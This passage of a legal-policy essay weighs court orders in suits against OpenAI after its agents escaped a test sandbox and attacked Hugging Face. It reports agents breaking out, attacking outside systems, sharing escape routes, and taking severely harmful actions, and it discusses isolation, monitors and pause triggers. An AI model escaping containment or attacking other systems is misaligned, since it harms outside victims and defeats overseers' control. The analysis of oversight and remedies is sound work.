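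The average may also mislead because it treats each attempt as separate. The agents in July shared a message board, where one that found a way out could tell the rest. In the extreme case, isolation stops all 100 attempts in 19 months out of 20 and none in the twentieth. The average is still five escapes a month, but all 100 happen in the same month, and a monitoring team that can handle five may not be able to handle 100. An isolation order should therefore separate agents from one another as well as from the internet, except where a test needs them to cooperate.

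### Orders that depend on what nobody can do

A judge could order OpenAI to make its models predictable, or to remove whatever leads them to attack other computers, but nobody could tell OpenAI how to comply or confirm that it had. The order would also be hard to enforce, because a California court can punish someone for contempt only if they were able to obey. OpenAI would argue that it could not obey, and the judge would have to decide which of the four meanings of "cannot" applied.

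Some states have asked for orders that raise this difficulty indirectly. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want the court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. No accepted test would let OpenAI prove this, so until one exists, the order would in effect ban it from developing such models. The states may intend this effect, but a judge should know about it before signing the order.

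In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. This request is easier to obey because OpenAI can hire or admit an overseer without knowing how to change a model's goals. The order's effect would depend on whether the overseer could stop a training run or only watch it.

The freeze the nonprofits seek is also technically possible, because a company can obey it by not training or using a stronger model. After Florida's motion, OpenAI said it had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. OpenAI set that condition and can decide when it has met it, whereas under an injunction it would have to persuade a judge.

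Checking compliance with a freeze would be harder than ordering one. An inspector could look for large training runs in records of computer use. But a new model may be better than the old one at mathematics and worse at hacking, so the court would have to choose the tests that define "more capable". It would also have to decide how much a person must direct a research project before an AI system is no longer conducting it autonomously.

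A more serious weakness is that the freeze would cap capability at the level of the companies' best systems on 12 November. OpenAI's most capable system that day was presumably at least as strong as the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI could keep using those models under the freeze and run the same test again in the same sandbox. The freeze might also hold back safety improvements, because a developer could make them only if the new model was no more capable than the old one. In a replay of one incident, for example, Anthropic's later models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5.

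The freeze would prevent the harm from models that do not exist yet, and that harm may be much larger. Bonta's suit would do less to prevent it, because OpenAI could satisfy every order in the table and still build far stronger agents with the same tendencies, relying on the sandbox to contain them.

### Should a court halt an industry?

The companies' most natural reply to the nonprofits is that a judge should not decide the future of an industry. The best-known precedent for that reply is *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), a New York case that does not bind California courts. Neighbours sued over dust and vibration from a cement plant near Albany. The plant was a nuisance that no available technology would have ended. The company had invested more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the permanent harm to the neighbours came to $185,000. New York's highest court let the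 plant keep running if the company paid them that sum.

The judges considered giving the company a deadline to find a solution and shutting the plant if the company failed. They decided against this because a solution would depend on research across the whole cement industry, which one company could not control. One judge dissented, partly because a company that had paid once for all future harm would have no reason to reduce that harm.

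The cement plant case helps the AI companies less than it seems to. The nonprofits have sued five of the leading developers, which employ many of the people most likely to find a solution, so a deadline could push them to find one. A freeze would also let the companies keep selling their existing models, whereas the cement plant would have had to close. The harm the nonprofits fear is far larger than $185,000, but it is also much less certain, which is likely to make a judge hesitate.

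California courts can also decline a claim under the Unfair Competition Law if deciding it would mean setting complex economic policy that is better left to legislators or an agency. The companies can point out that California's legislature considered frontier AI in 2025 and passed SB 53, whose disclosure requirements assume that developers will keep releasing new models. The nonprofits can answer that a disclosure law does not permit a nuisance. Both arguments are respectable, but a cautious judge could easily use the first to avoid deciding the claim.

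If the judge refuses a halt, the nonprofits may get little, because private plaintiffs cannot win damages or civil penalties under this law. The judge could grant a narrower order, such as one requiring isolated tests. But the plaintiffs have argued that no reliable method of control exists, so they would have to explain why such a precaution was worth ordering.

Bonta has the opposite difficulty. A judge can grant his requests without shutting anything down, and because he represents the state, he doesn't have to show that he lost money. But by arguing that ordinary precautions would have prevented the attack, he strengthens OpenAI's case for continuing once it has taken them. The order he seeks would also bind only OpenAI, though Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organisations' systems.

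### OpenAI's reply

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said Bonta's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had responded to the break-in by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for recognising when agents stray from their instructions.

He is right that other developers have the problem, as Gray Swan's comparison showed. But this answers only the part of Bonta's complaint about how the models behave. It does not explain why OpenAI learned of a two-and-a-half-day attack from the victim. On that point, a comparison would help OpenAI only if its rivals tested equally dangerous agents with equally weak isolation and monitoring, and even then it might show that several companies had been careless.

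The reply also carries a risk, because OpenAI is a defendant in both cases. Its best answer to the nonprofits is that known precautions can keep its agents under control, so nobody needs to halt development. But its best answer to Bonta is that nobody could have prevented the attack. The plaintiffs in each case can quote the answer OpenAI gives in the other.

The improvements since July similarly raise the question of whether OpenAI could have strengthened its safeguards in June. California's evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using later precautions to prove fault, because companies might otherwise put off taking them. Bonta may still be able to use the improvements to show that earlier precautions were possible, if OpenAI disputes that.

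### Combining the two theories

Bonta has already joined the two theories in one respect, by treating OpenAI's inability to predict its models' behavior as a reason it should have been more careful. On that view, a developer that cannot predict what an agent will do makes a choice each time it runs one near an open connection. This is close to Ramakrishnan's argument that releasing a model can itself be careless, but it applies to a test inside the company.

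A court order based on the same reasoning could let OpenAI continue its dangerous tests only while it contained them. If an agent escaped to an outside computer, that kind of test would automatically pause until the court's monitor had found the escape route and confirmed that OpenAI had closed it. OpenAI would not have to remove any goal, but it would lose testing time whenever a goal led to real harm. The order would also specify in advance who could require a stop and when tests could resume, which Perez found that AI laws seldom do.

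The judge would have to define the trigger for a pause carefully. If OpenAI lost control 80 times in a year and each loss stopped all testing for two weeks, the pauses would total 160 weeks, and the order would amount to the halt that the nonprofits want. For a milder order, the judge could pause only tests of the same kind, and only when an agent had reached a computer outside the company. OpenAI would then have a reason to call a serious escape minor, so the monitor would have to classify the incidents, using the full records that Bonta says he has not received.
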